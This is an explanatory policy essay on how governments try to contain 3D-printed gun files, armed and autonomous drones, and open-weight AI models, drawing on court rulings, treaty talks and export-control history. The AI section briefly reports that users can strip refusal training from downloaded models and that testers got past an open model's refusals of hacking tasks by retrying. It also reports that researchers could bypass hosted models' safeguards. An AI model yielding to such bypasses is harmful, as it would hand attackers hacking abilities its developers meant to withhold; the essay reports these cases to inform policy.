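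Meanwhile, the federal government moved most ordinary guns from the State Department's export rules to the Commerce Department's. It published the change in January 2020, but litigation delayed the part on gun files until May 2021. The Commerce rules require a licence to post a file online if a machine can use it directly to make a gun's frame or receiver, the part that American law treats as the gun itself. They do not stop Americans from sharing the file with one another within the United States. Defense Distributed can comply by checking who its customers are, but anonymous people who host copies abroad have no reason to comply. The complaint that rules restrain only people willing to follow them is therefore largely correct for gun files.

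### Whether a gun file is speech

Disputes over encryption first led American courts to consider whether computer code is speech. Around 2000, two appeals courts sided with professors who wanted to publish encryption programs without an export licence, although one decision was later withdrawn. The judges reasoned that programmers use code to explain ideas to one another. In its dispute with New Jersey, Defense Distributed relied on these cases and argued that all code deserves the same protection.

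*Is Code Protected Speech?* describes how a unanimous panel rejected that argument in February 2026. Judge Krause wrote that code counts as speech only if somebody uses it, or means to use it, to express something. An earlier court had compared code to a musical score, which musicians can read even though most people cannot. Krause replied that playing music is always expressive, whereas code can make a machine do something without communicating anything. She thought aeronautical charts were a better comparison. Courts have treated them as products, like a compass, even though they contain information.

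The Third Circuit dismissed the case because Defense Distributed had not explained how people used each kind of file and had declined a chance to add the details. A later plaintiff could still show that some gun files are expressive. The ruling is therefore narrower than Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier* suggests. That article, written by lawyers for a gun-control group, takes the ruling as confirmation that states may restrict the sharing of these files. In April the court refused to rehear the case, as Knapp (2026) reports in *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*. In August Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates is protected "without more". The justices have told New Jersey to respond, according to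 Edwards (2026) in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, but they have not agreed to hear the case.

The answer will affect other disputes, including those over AI model weights, but it will make little difference to how easily someone can find a gun file. If New Jersey wins, it can prosecute distributors it can identify and reach, but the copies from 2013 will remain, along with many later designs by people unconnected with the company.

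### What people have done with the files

No reliable count of printed guns exists for the United States or the world. US police sent federal authorities about 1,600 privately made guns in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, but Lieb notes that the Justice Department did not report how many were printed. Kits probably account for most of the increase, since companies were selling them in large numbers. Police also became better at recognising and reporting homemade guns. Federal agents trace roughly half a million guns a year, and only about one in twenty of those are homemade guns of any kind.

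One of the few separate counts of printed guns comes from Everytown for Gun Safety, which collected data from twenty American cities. Recoveries there rose from around 30 in 2020 to around 300 in 2024. *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan and Everytown for Gun Safety Announce Legislation* (2026), from the office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, cites the count as evidence of an escalating threat. The growth is fast, but it starts from a very small number, and Everytown campaigns for the laws that the figures support.

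International figures are even less precise. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime reported in 2020 that countries had seized about 550,000 firearms over two years, but it could not give a reliable worldwide total for printed ones. Tallies often combine arrests for having a file, a few printed parts or a finished gun, which makes the number of usable weapons hard to estimate. Europol, the European Union's police agency, has noted right-wing extremists' interest in printed guns in its terrorism reports.

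Known attacks with printed guns are rare, and most involve hybrids. In 2019 a right-wing extremist in Halle, Germany, attacked a synagogue with several homemade guns, some of which had printed parts. He said he wanted to show that improvised weapons worked. He killed two people, but his guns jammed repeatedly and he failed to get inside. Police say the gun used to kill the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare in New York in 2024 was probably printed, although reports describe it as a hybrid.

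The best-known armed groups to print guns are in Myanmar, where opponents of the 2021 military coup made hybrids. These guns were poor, but they seem to have been most useful in the early months, when the groups had few other weapons. The groups relied on them less as they captured or bought factory-made guns.

In *3-D Printing the Bomb?* (2015), Matthew Kroenig and Tristan Volpe warned that governments might also use advanced printers to make parts for nuclear programmes and evade export controls. In 2017 US Army engineers demonstrated a grenade launcher with nearly all its parts printed, but they had industrial machines and a military laboratory, which hobbyists don't have. A printer can replace a supplier of specialised parts, but a nuclear programme would still need uranium, and a grenade launcher would still need explosives.

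### What printing adds to the existing supply

The effect of a printed gun depends on how easily its maker could have got another gun. The Small Arms Survey, a research institute in Geneva, estimated in 2018 that American civilians owned about 393 million guns, or 120 for every 100 people. Japanese civilians owned about 0.3 per 100. Even tens of thousands of printed guns would hardly change the American total. In the United States, printing mainly offers a way around background checks and serial numbers, which appeals to teenagers and people with criminal convictions.

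Each printed gun makes more difference in a country with few guns. A British or Japanese criminal may not know anyone who can supply a factory-made pistol, but could print a gun from a file instead. Printed guns compete there with other illegal guns, such as smuggled ones and converted replicas. The man who assassinated the former Japanese prime minister Shinzo Abe in 2022 used a homemade gun that he had not printed. His case shows that neither strict laws nor removing every gun file from the internet would stop every determined person. But gun killings in Japan are extremely rare, which suggests that very few people are willing to make a gun when they cannot buy one.

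### Laws against making and possessing

Some countries punish possession of the file. New South Wales, in Australia, made it an offence in 2015 to possess a digital blueprint for a printed gun without authorisation, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. Singapore and Canada later passed laws on gun files, and Japan imprisoned a man in 2014 for making printed guns under its existing law. Possession offences let police act before someone builds a weapon. They do not help police find a file that its owner never mentions, and nobody has a good estimate of how many people they deter.

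American states mostly target manufacture and distribution. Eleven generally prohibit printed guns, and six more require serial numbers on them, according to a count by Everytown cited in Lieb. News From The States' *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms* lists six states that passed or tightened laws on printed or untraceable guns in 2026: Colorado, Maine, New Jersey, New York, Virginia and Washington. The California Department of Justice (2025) told police forces that California allows lawsuits against people who distribute gun files to unlicensed individuals and has made it a crime to help someone manufacture a gun unlawfully.

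### Rules on kits and ammunition

Kits are easier to regulate than files because a company has to make and ship them. A 2022 federal rule requires makers of kits and some unfinished parts to obtain licences, put serial numbers on their products and run background checks on buyers. Opponents argued that a box of unfinished parts was not a "firearm" under the Gun Control Act of 1968. The Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. Farrar reports in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* that the court held that "weapon" can describe "unfinished objects when their intended function is clear". The government had told the justices that someone using one kit for the first time had turned it into a gun in 21 minutes.

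The Supreme Court decided only that the agency had the power to make the rule. In August 2026 a Texas judge ruled that the rule violates the constitutional right to bear arms, according to Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026). He blocked its enforcement against Defense Distributed and, for some of the company's products, against members of the Second Amendment Foundation, but everyone else must still follow it.

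California offers some evidence that such rules work. Police there recovered 17% fewer ghost guns in crimes in 2025 than in the year before, and 37% fewer than in 2021, according to *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026). State laws and lawsuits against kit makers may have contributed as much as the federal rule. Gun homicides in California also fell by 19% in 2025, so that year's decline in ghost guns may largely reflect a decline in gun crime. The figures also do not count printed guns separately. Recoveries of those could have risen while kits became scarcer, because a rule on kits does not stop a person from printing the regulated part instead of buying it.

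Governments can also restrict ammunition, without which even a well-made printed gun is useless. British gun owners generally need a certificate to buy it, and the certificate limits how much they may hold. California has checked ammunition buyers' backgrounds since 2019, although gun owners have challenged the system in court. In its first months, the system turned away far more eligible buyers than prohibited ones, mostly because of mismatched records. It is hard to know how many shootings these limits prevent, because a buyer may need only a few rounds, and the Halle attacker had made some of his own.

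### Printers that refuse gun files

New York and California now want 3D printers to block the printing of gun parts. In May 2026 New York passed a law that will require printers sold in the state to compare each design with a library of gun parts and refuse to print any that are too similar. Experts will recommend standards, and the requirement will begin in 2029, or later if they find the technology is not ready.

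The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026) announced a similar but much more conditional law on 26 September. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026) requires nothing of printer makers unless ASTM International, a private standards organisation, publishes a standard showing that blocking is feasible. The state must start looking for one by July 2027. It then has up to two years to write its rules, and manufacturers get another year to comply. If a standard exists by the first check and officials use all their time, the requirement will take effect in mid-2030. If there is none by 1 July 2029, the state may stop looking. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) show that legislators removed fixed dates and a provision that would have made it a crime to disable the blocking software in order to make guns.

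An employee of a company that develops shape-matching software told Lieb that the technology is mature. Bill Decker, who heads the Association of 3D Printing, supports both states' legislation but said "it's not going to work", because criminals will alter their designs or print elsewhere. EFF, a digital rights group, calls blocking unfeasible and a threat to privacy and free expression. Its spokesman Rory Mir says that a harmless pipe or wall hook can resemble a gun part, and that sending every design to an online checker would expose people's private work. Supporters answer that the software only has to discourage people. Farrar notes that laws have often changed behaviour by removing the easiest option.

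Blocking resembles the screening of DNA orders, but it is easier to get around. A DNA company can refuse to ship an order, while a printer sits in its owner's home, and the owner may be able to change its software. The laws also leave millions of existing printers unchanged. No such requirement has taken effect anywhere, so there is no evidence yet of how many people it would stop.

### Why the spread of files has not been a catastrophe

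Governments failed to contain the first gun files even though they knew who had published them and he took them down within days. This is good evidence that a small, useful file becomes permanent almost as soon as it is public, and that somebody will eventually use it.

The consequences of printed guns have been limited because one gun can kill only a few people before its user is stopped, and because many people who print a gun could have obtained one another way. Police can investigate each shooting, and legislators can adjust the rules after seeing what went wrong. The "easy nukes" imagined by Nick Bostrom would be as easy to make as a printed gun, but just one could destroy a city.

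The same difference affects how useful an imperfect control is. If 100 people would each print a gun and kill one person with it, controls that stop 90 of them save 90 lives. If 100 people would each release a pathogen able to kill millions, equally effective controls would still allow ten releases, and one could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Imperfect controls can therefore be very useful for guns, but they would offer much less protection against such a pathogen unless very few people ever tried to make it.

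## Armed drones and autonomous weapons

The operator of a small armed drone can stay kilometres from the victim and watch through its camera, whereas someone with a printed gun has to get close. Both technologies grew out of hobbies, but printed guns remain marginal, while armies now use small drones by the million.

### Ordinary parts and public software

Most of these drones are built much like the ones people race or use to film weddings. Shops sell the motors, batteries, cameras and radios, and the small computer that keeps the aircraft level. Much of the software is public. ArduPilot, a free autopilot program that hobbyists began writing in the late 2000s, can fly an aircraft along a planned route. Ukraine reportedly used it in June 2025, when its agents hid 117 drones in lorries inside Russia and attacked several air bases, one of them more than 4,000 km from Ukraine.

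Most countries license explosives and detonators strictly, which makes them an effective point of control in peacetime, but in a war zone fighters can take munitions from stores or the battlefield. Armies also want equipment that few hobbyists buy, such as good heat-sensing cameras and radios that resist jamming (deliberate interference with the signal). Many governments restrict exports of this equipment. Learning to fly a drone through video goggles takes weeks of practice, but armies have found that they can teach this tacit knowledge to thousands of people at a time.

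Most of the commercial parts come from China, which could in principle stop exporting them. Since September 2024, Chinese exporters may not sell any civilian drone, even one not on the export control list, if they know the buyer wants it for military use. DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, stopped selling in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but both armies kept getting its products through middlemen. Such controls raise prices and cause delays, but they have not stopped either side from getting drones.

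### How armed groups and armies adopted them

The Islamic State was the first armed group to use small drones in large numbers. In October 2016, one of its drones exploded while Kurdish fighters in Iraq were examining it, killing two of them. During the battle for Mosul, the group dropped grenades from drones that anyone could buy. An American commander later said it had flown about 70 drones in one day. Criminals later began using armed drones too, and Mexico's defence ministry counted about 260 attacks with explosive-carrying drones in the first eight months of 2023.

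Governments then adopted the same technology on an industrial scale. Ukraine says it made about 2.2 million drones in 2024, and President Putin said Russian forces received more than 1.5 million that year. India reported that Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones across the border in a single night in May 2025. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called drones the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation and said they caused most of that year's casualties in Ukraine (quoted in Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

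Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London defence institute, estimated in February 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. Even with a 70% failure rate, a $500 drone would cost about $1,700 per hit, which is less than the price of a single large artillery shell.

Drone attacks often harm civilians. Deen writes that drone attacks in Sudan's civil war reportedly killed at least 19 people, ten of them children, over one weekend in late 2026. In October a Sudanese official said that one attack had killed more than 150. Both sides have used larger military drones made abroad as well as small commercial ones, so foreign governments could limit some of these attacks by refusing to supply the military drones. Such a refusal would have made little difference to the Islamic State in Mosul.

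### Who chooses the target

News reports often call all of these weapons autonomous, although in most of them a person still makes the important decisions.

| Type of control | Who chooses the target | Who steers at the end | If the enemy jams the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | A person | A person | The drone usually misses |
| Automatic guidance in the last stretch | A person | Software | The drone can still hit the chosen target |
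| Autonomous weapon | Software, within limits set before launch | Software | The drone can still search and attack |

Automatic guidance became valuable because pilots often lose the signal just before impact, when the drone flies low or comes near a jammer. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software tracks it and steers the drone towards it. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that automatic navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%. The figures rest largely on accounts from the Ukrainian side, but even half that improvement would be a strong reason to adopt the software.

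Some weapons that choose their own targets are decades old. Israel's Harpy, developed by the early 1990s, circles over an area and dives at any enemy radar it detects. Recognising a radar by its signal is much easier than telling a soldier from a farmer or recognising that a soldier is trying to surrender. Diplomats mostly worry about weapons that would have to make these harder distinctions.

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by the Geneva expert group on these weapons, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. On a natural reading, this leaves out a drone that only follows a target its pilot has marked. But the same camera, computer and recognition software could be used in both kinds of weapon, so the legal difference may come down to whether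 the program requires a person to mark the target.

### Export rules written for missiles

The main international agreement on exporting drones is the Missile Technology Control Regime. It is a set of common guidelines, not a treaty, and each member applies them through its own export laws. Seven Western governments announced it in 1987 to keep other countries from acquiring missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It now has 35 members, including Russia and, since 2016, India, but not China.

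This purpose explains the regime's thresholds. Under the regime, members should almost never export a complete rocket or unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. The weight was roughly that of a simple nuclear warhead, and the distance was about the shortest that would matter strategically between neighbouring enemies. A second, less strict category includes drones that can fly 300 km but carry less than 500 kg. A small attack drone that carries 2 kg for 10 km has 1/250 of the threshold payload and 1/30 of the threshold range. Lowering the thresholds that far would also cover farm sprayers and camera drones, so exporters would need millions of licences.

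The regime also covers "technology", which it defines to include technical data, such as drawings, models and manuals, and technical assistance, such as training and consulting. A company may need a licence to email a drawing abroad or to teach a foreign engineer how to use it. Customs officers will rarely see such transfers, so governments depend on company records, visa checks and intelligence. Published technology is exempt, as it is under the Wassenaar Arrangement, so the rules don't cover a free autopilot program, however useful it is to an army.

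Russia learned to produce the Shahed attack drone with Iranian help. The Shahed carries about 50 kg for well over 1,000 km, which puts it in the less strict category of the Missile Technology Control Regime. In August 2023 the *Washington Post* described leaked documents from a Russian factory that planned to build 6,000 of the drones by 2025, starting with Iranian kits and moving to Russian parts. Iran supplied technical information, and Russian staff went there to learn. Iran does not belong to the regime. Russia does, but the guidelines restrict members' exports, not their imports. Unlike Abdul Qadeer Khan's centrifuge customers, Russia also had an aircraft industry that could put the help to use.

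A design can also spread without shared files or training. American engineers made a cheap drone modelled on the Shahed, and the United States announced in December 2025 that it had sent some to the Middle East. The United States has also loosened its interpretation of the missile guidelines. In 2020 it moved slower large drones into the less strict category, and in September 2025 it began to review large drone exports more like aircraft exports. American manufacturers had complained that they were losing sales to competitors in countries outside the regime. The guidelines still help to restrict large missiles, but they were never likely to stop small drones from spreading.

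### The proposed two-part ban

Many governments want to restrict what a drone's software may decide, instead of trying to keep people from obtaining drones. They have discussed this since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that contains the ban on blinding lasers. The convention's 128 members make decisions by consensus.

Most supporters favour prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, set out an influential version of this approach in 2021. Its proposal would prohibit weapons whose effects their users cannot adequately predict, and weapons designed or used to attack people. Other autonomous weapons would be legal only with limits on their targets and on where and how long they operate, and with a person able to step in. Under these rules, an army could use a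 radar-hunting drone over the sea for an hour, but could not send out drones to find and kill anyone who looked like a soldier.

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly called for new international law on autonomous weapons. Guterres asked states to conclude a binding agreement by 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots (2023), a coalition that campaigns for one. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding agreement at the November 2026 conference.

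The United States prefers voluntary norms. The Pentagon's own rules require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but do not require a person to approve each attack. Washington has also become more hostile to UN involvement. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, it voted against a separate resolution on military AI in 2025 after supporting a similar one the year before, and said the 2025 resolution risked leading towards global governance of military AI.

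Russia argues that the existing laws of war are enough. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could make it easier to obey the law. He accepted that people must control these weapons but wanted each state to decide how.

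China's position is harder to classify. In 2018 it announced support for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it has since defined unacceptable weapons so narrowly that hardly any real weapon would qualify. Under its definition, nobody can stop the weapon once it starts, and the weapon learns and expands its own abilities. At the September meeting, China said only that it supported developing rules by consensus.

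India has argued that a binding agreement would be premature and that talks belong under the convention, where it has a veto. The United Nations record of the 2023 committee vote shows that India voted with Russia against the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, while China abstained. India expects to face Chinese and Pakistani drones, so it has little reason to accept limits those two countries might avoid.

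### How the 2026 talks ended

Early in 2026, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the expert group, did not expect states to meet the deadline. But the group finished its own task after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. On the night of 4 September, its members agreed on a set of "elements" that could go into a future instrument, according to Italy's delegation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026).

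The agreed elements include a description of the weapons, a requirement for human judgement and control, steps to reduce risks, and measures on responsibility. In den Bosch called this "a monumental result", but Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Stop Killer Robots (2026) noted in August that over 70 states had already said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's work.

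The convention's review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, had to decide whether to start those negotiations. Russia objected to the European Union's speaking rights and blocked the opening session, so delegates met informally all week, according to Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official whom Deen interviewed. By the middle of the conference, campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement.

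Delegates gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Rauf pointed out that the text avoids the word "negotiate", and said that Russia insisted on dropping a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". States will decide only after the drafting whether the result should be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, defended the decision as a "significant step forward". In ICRC (2026), the Red Cross committee regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding agreement.

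The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions on autonomous weapons without consensus, but they are not binding. It adopted *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, in December of that year. Its disarmament committee approved another resolution in the autumn of 2026 with 163 states in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

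The majority could write a treaty somewhere else, as governments did with landmines and cluster bombs. In den Bosch mentioned this possibility early in the year, and Rauf thinks it depends on what happens over the next two years. Participating countries could agree on strict rules quickly because no opponent would have a veto. But the United States and Russia would probably stay out, and several European countries have recently left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia.

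### Workshops and factories

Opponents of a ban say that hostile states and individuals would build autonomous weapons anyway. This argument is stronger for autonomous weapons than for nuclear weapons, because building them requires no material as rare as plutonium. Anyone can download software that recognises people and vehicles, and buy a small computer that can run it. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has warned that autonomous weapons could soon be widely accessible. He gives this as a reason to agree on a treaty quickly, but a sceptic can use the same warning to argue that it is already too late.

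Supporters can reply that a ban can be useful without stopping every improvised device. It can stop arms companies from mass-producing autonomous weapons and selling them openly, and armies from training with them and planning around them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and three co-authors argued along these lines in a 2018 exchange with Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who had helped write the American rules. They were most worried about how many weapons a few people could launch. A thousand piloted drones in the air at once need about a thousand pilots, while a small team could launch a thousand that choose their own targets. A government or group could then kill on a scale that used to take an army.

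Scharre doubted that governments would mass-produce small drones to kill civilians, and thought that defences, some as simple as wire netting, would limit what terrorists could do. Ukrainian and Russian troops now hang nets over roads to stop drones, which partly supports him. But the nets protect only some roads, and both governments have shown they can mass-produce small attack drones when they have a military reason.

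The history of piloted drones supports the claim that scale matters. The Islamic State had territory, money and workshops, yet its busiest reported day involved about 70 flights. Ukraine made an average of about 6,000 drones a day in 2024. The comparison is rough because it sets flights against production, and the Islamic State reused its aircraft. It still suggests that a ban that kept autonomous weapons out of factories could prevent most of the possible harm, even if it stopped no hidden workshops.

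The factories that could make autonomous weapons already exist, and the piloted drones they make would remain legal under a ban. A chemical weapons ban can close a sarin plant because sarin has almost no peaceful use. A ban on autonomous weapons would leave millions of piloted drones in production, and many of the newer ones carry the computer and camera needed for automatic guidance. A government could comply in peacetime, then install software that made the drones autonomous when a war began. Centrifuge plants pose a similar problem for inspectors because they can enrich uranium for reactors or bombs, but a drone factory would not need to change its production line.

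A sudden switch would be hard to do well. An army has to test the software in different weather and terrain, and against camouflage, to know that it will not attack the army's own soldiers. Officers have to learn when to rely on it. Under a ban, a government would have to do this in secret, with fewer people and less realistic exercises, and its companies could not recover the cost through exports. A ban would probably have most of its effect by making this preparation harder. It would have less effect on Russia and Ukraine while they are at war, because they can test new software in combat every day and they lose most of their drones to signal loss.

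Armed groups have less need for autonomy. They have mostly used drones that are piloted or fly to fixed coordinates, which are good enough to hit a base or a building. If arms companies sold reliable autonomous weapons, some would reach these groups through theft, corruption or a sponsoring government. The General Assembly's 2025 resolution, quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), lists spread to "unauthorized recipients and non-State actors" as a concern. Improvised autonomous weapons would probably be less reliable, but that would do little to reduce the danger if their makers did not care whom they hit.

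### Checking what the software does

A ban can reassure rivals only if each can tell whether the others are obeying it. An inspector who examines a drone cannot know what software its owner will load later. Governments would also hesitate to show their targeting software to foreigners, who could use it to learn how to fool the weapon.

Even battlefield evidence may not establish whether a drone attacked autonomously. Wreckage can reveal which parts the drone contained, but it rarely shows whether a person made the final decision to attack. In 2021, a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in 2020, and described it as programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. The panel did not say that the drone had chosen a target by itself or killed anyone, though many newspapers reported the first killing by an autonomous weapon. The manufacturer said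 that a person has to approve each attack.

Mark Gubrud and the physicist Jürgen Altmann suggested in 2013 that armies record the evidence themselves. For each attack, the weapon system would save what the operator saw and ordered. The army would keep the file secret but hand over its hash, a short code calculated from the contents. If somebody later questioned an attack, investigators could ask for the file and recalculate the hash. A match would show that nobody had altered the file since the army handed over the original hash.

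This method would let an honest government prove that a person had approved a particular attack without publishing all its military secrets. It would not expose a government that flew unrecorded drones alongside recorded ones, or one that falsified a record before handing over the code, since the false record would match the code. The method suits expensive weapons with permanent crews better than $500 drones that soldiers modify near the front.

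Outsiders have a fair chance of noticing some of what a treaty might forbid, such as open sales and routine use of autonomous weapons. A company that sells such a weapon widely has to describe it to customers, and when a large army trains thousands of soldiers to use one, some of them will talk or post videos. Outsiders are unlikely to find software that a government has written, tested in secret and stored for a war.

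## AI models that anyone can download

An AI model's abilities depend on its weights, the numbers that its developer adjusts during training. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models on servers they control, and customers use these "closed" or "hosted" models by sending requests over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights online, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately and alter it.

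A file of model weights is closer to a finished product than a centrifuge drawing is. Abdul Qadeer Khan's customers still had to make or buy thousands of precise parts, and someone with a file for a 3D-printed gun still needs a printer and ammunition. The developer of an open-weight model has already done the training, which is the most expensive step, and anyone with a suitable computer can load the file and run the model. According to an article in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, an adversary who holds the weights can run the model without restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes or study it to build a competitor.

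A model's weights are the result of training, but unlike a blueprint, they don't include instructions for repeating the process. Many developers also keep their data and methods private. Someone who downloads a model can adapt it fairly cheaply but can't easily train a better one from scratch.

### What a user still needs

Running a downloaded model mainly requires computing power, and the amount varies enormously between models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares several open models. The smaller version of gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025, needs 16 gigabytes of memory, about as much as a good laptop has. Moonshot, a Chinese company, recommends at least 64 AI processors for its Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. At half a byte per weight, the model would take up about 1.4 terabytes. It would fit on an ordinary external disk, but very few people own machines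 that could run it. Everyone else would have to rent machines from a cloud company or use a smaller model.

A user also needs whatever the task requires outside the computer. Someone who uses a model to learn laboratory work still needs a laboratory. A model may help a criminal break into a network, but the criminal still has to choose a victim, avoid the police and turn the access into money.

A developer's safeguards are a weak obstacle to misuse of a downloaded model. Companies train most models to refuse dangerous requests, and on a hosted model they can also watch for suspicious use, ban customers and repair bypassed safeguards. They have none of these controls over a private copy, and users can often undo the refusal training too, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in July 2026. When one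 open model refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI compared open and closed models on two kinds of hacking test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, some of which a technically minded beginner could do and others of which need an expert. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. The second kind was a simulated attack on a company network. In one such attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older.

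AISI therefore estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind in hacking ability. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The open models were also cheaper. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

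The estimate is based on two open models in one field. The simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the attack. The testers also made little effort to get the most out of the open models, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller. An earlier AISI report, using outside data on general ability, found a similar gap of four to eight months.

In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If open models stayed four to seven months behind, they would have matched those two between August and November. AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether they would.

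Chinese companies publish the strongest open models. DeepSeek and Alibaba dominate worldwide use of such models, according to CFG, a European think tank, while the leading American systems remain closed. Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, the Jamestown Foundation reports. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, had said he was surprised that Beijing still allowed a company to release the weights of such a capable model. An American rule on publication would not bind these Chinese companies.

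### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States has tried to contain powerful software before. Until the late 1990s it treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies could generally export only versions weak enough to break. A typical export version used a 40-bit key, which has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student used about 120 workstations to search through them, and after eight days he could read a message protected by the export version of the Netscape web browser. Each extra bit doubles the work, so his method was far too slow to break the 128-bit keys that Americans could use at home.

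US export controls did not keep strong encryption inside the country. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. Since the rules did not cover printed books, his supporters later published the program's code on paper, shipped it to Europe and scanned it back into computers. Foreign companies also wrote their own programs. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. The government lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000.

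While they lasted, the export controls on encryption kept it weak in many ordinary products, which helped American eavesdroppers. Companies left the weak export settings in their software long after the law changed, and in 2015 security researchers showed that attackers could make many websites use them. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, writes that controls on software and data have a much worse record than controls on physical goods.

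A good programmer could write an encryption program alone from published mathematics, but only a few companies can train a leading AI model. Governments therefore have a better chance of controlling a model before its release than they had with encryption, but no better chance afterwards.

If a company testing an unreleased model found a weakness in the encryption that banks and websites use, it could keep the method secret while people replaced the old encryption. That would gain time that PGP's opponents could not have gained by chasing copies. But another company might find the same weakness independently. If open models remained only months behind, someone might also use one to find it before many organisations had switched.

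### The directive against Claude

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreigner could use two of its hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. An American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and reach the models' full hacking abilities, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and said other companies' models had them too.

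The order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at short notice, so it turned both models off for everybody. Willison (2026), a programmer, had set his computer to send Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. That evening it received a reply just before 9:58 Eastern time and an error message at 9:59.

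Commerce used an "is informed" letter, by which it tells a company privately that a particular export needs a licence. It has often used such letters to stop sales of chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter relied on two powers:

- Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Commerce may set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
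- Under its own regulations, Commerce may require a licence when an export could reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second power fits the order badly, because most foreigners have nothing to do with those services. A more basic doubt was whether using a hosted model is an export at all. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user of Fable 5 receives answers and never sees the weights. The Commerce Department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is generally not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access.

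Commerce could reply that a user can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to many questions. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. Harvard Law Review finds the argument weak because the rules on releases inside the country do not cover ordinary finished programs, even though a skilled person can work out some of the underlying code from them. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers.

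On 26 June a second letter allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to add safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain because people could get similar abilities elsewhere. The government may also have lifted the restriction because it had got what it wanted. Coercive persuasion took 18 days with Anthropic, compared with more than twenty years with Libya, because Anthropic had customers to lose and could change its product.

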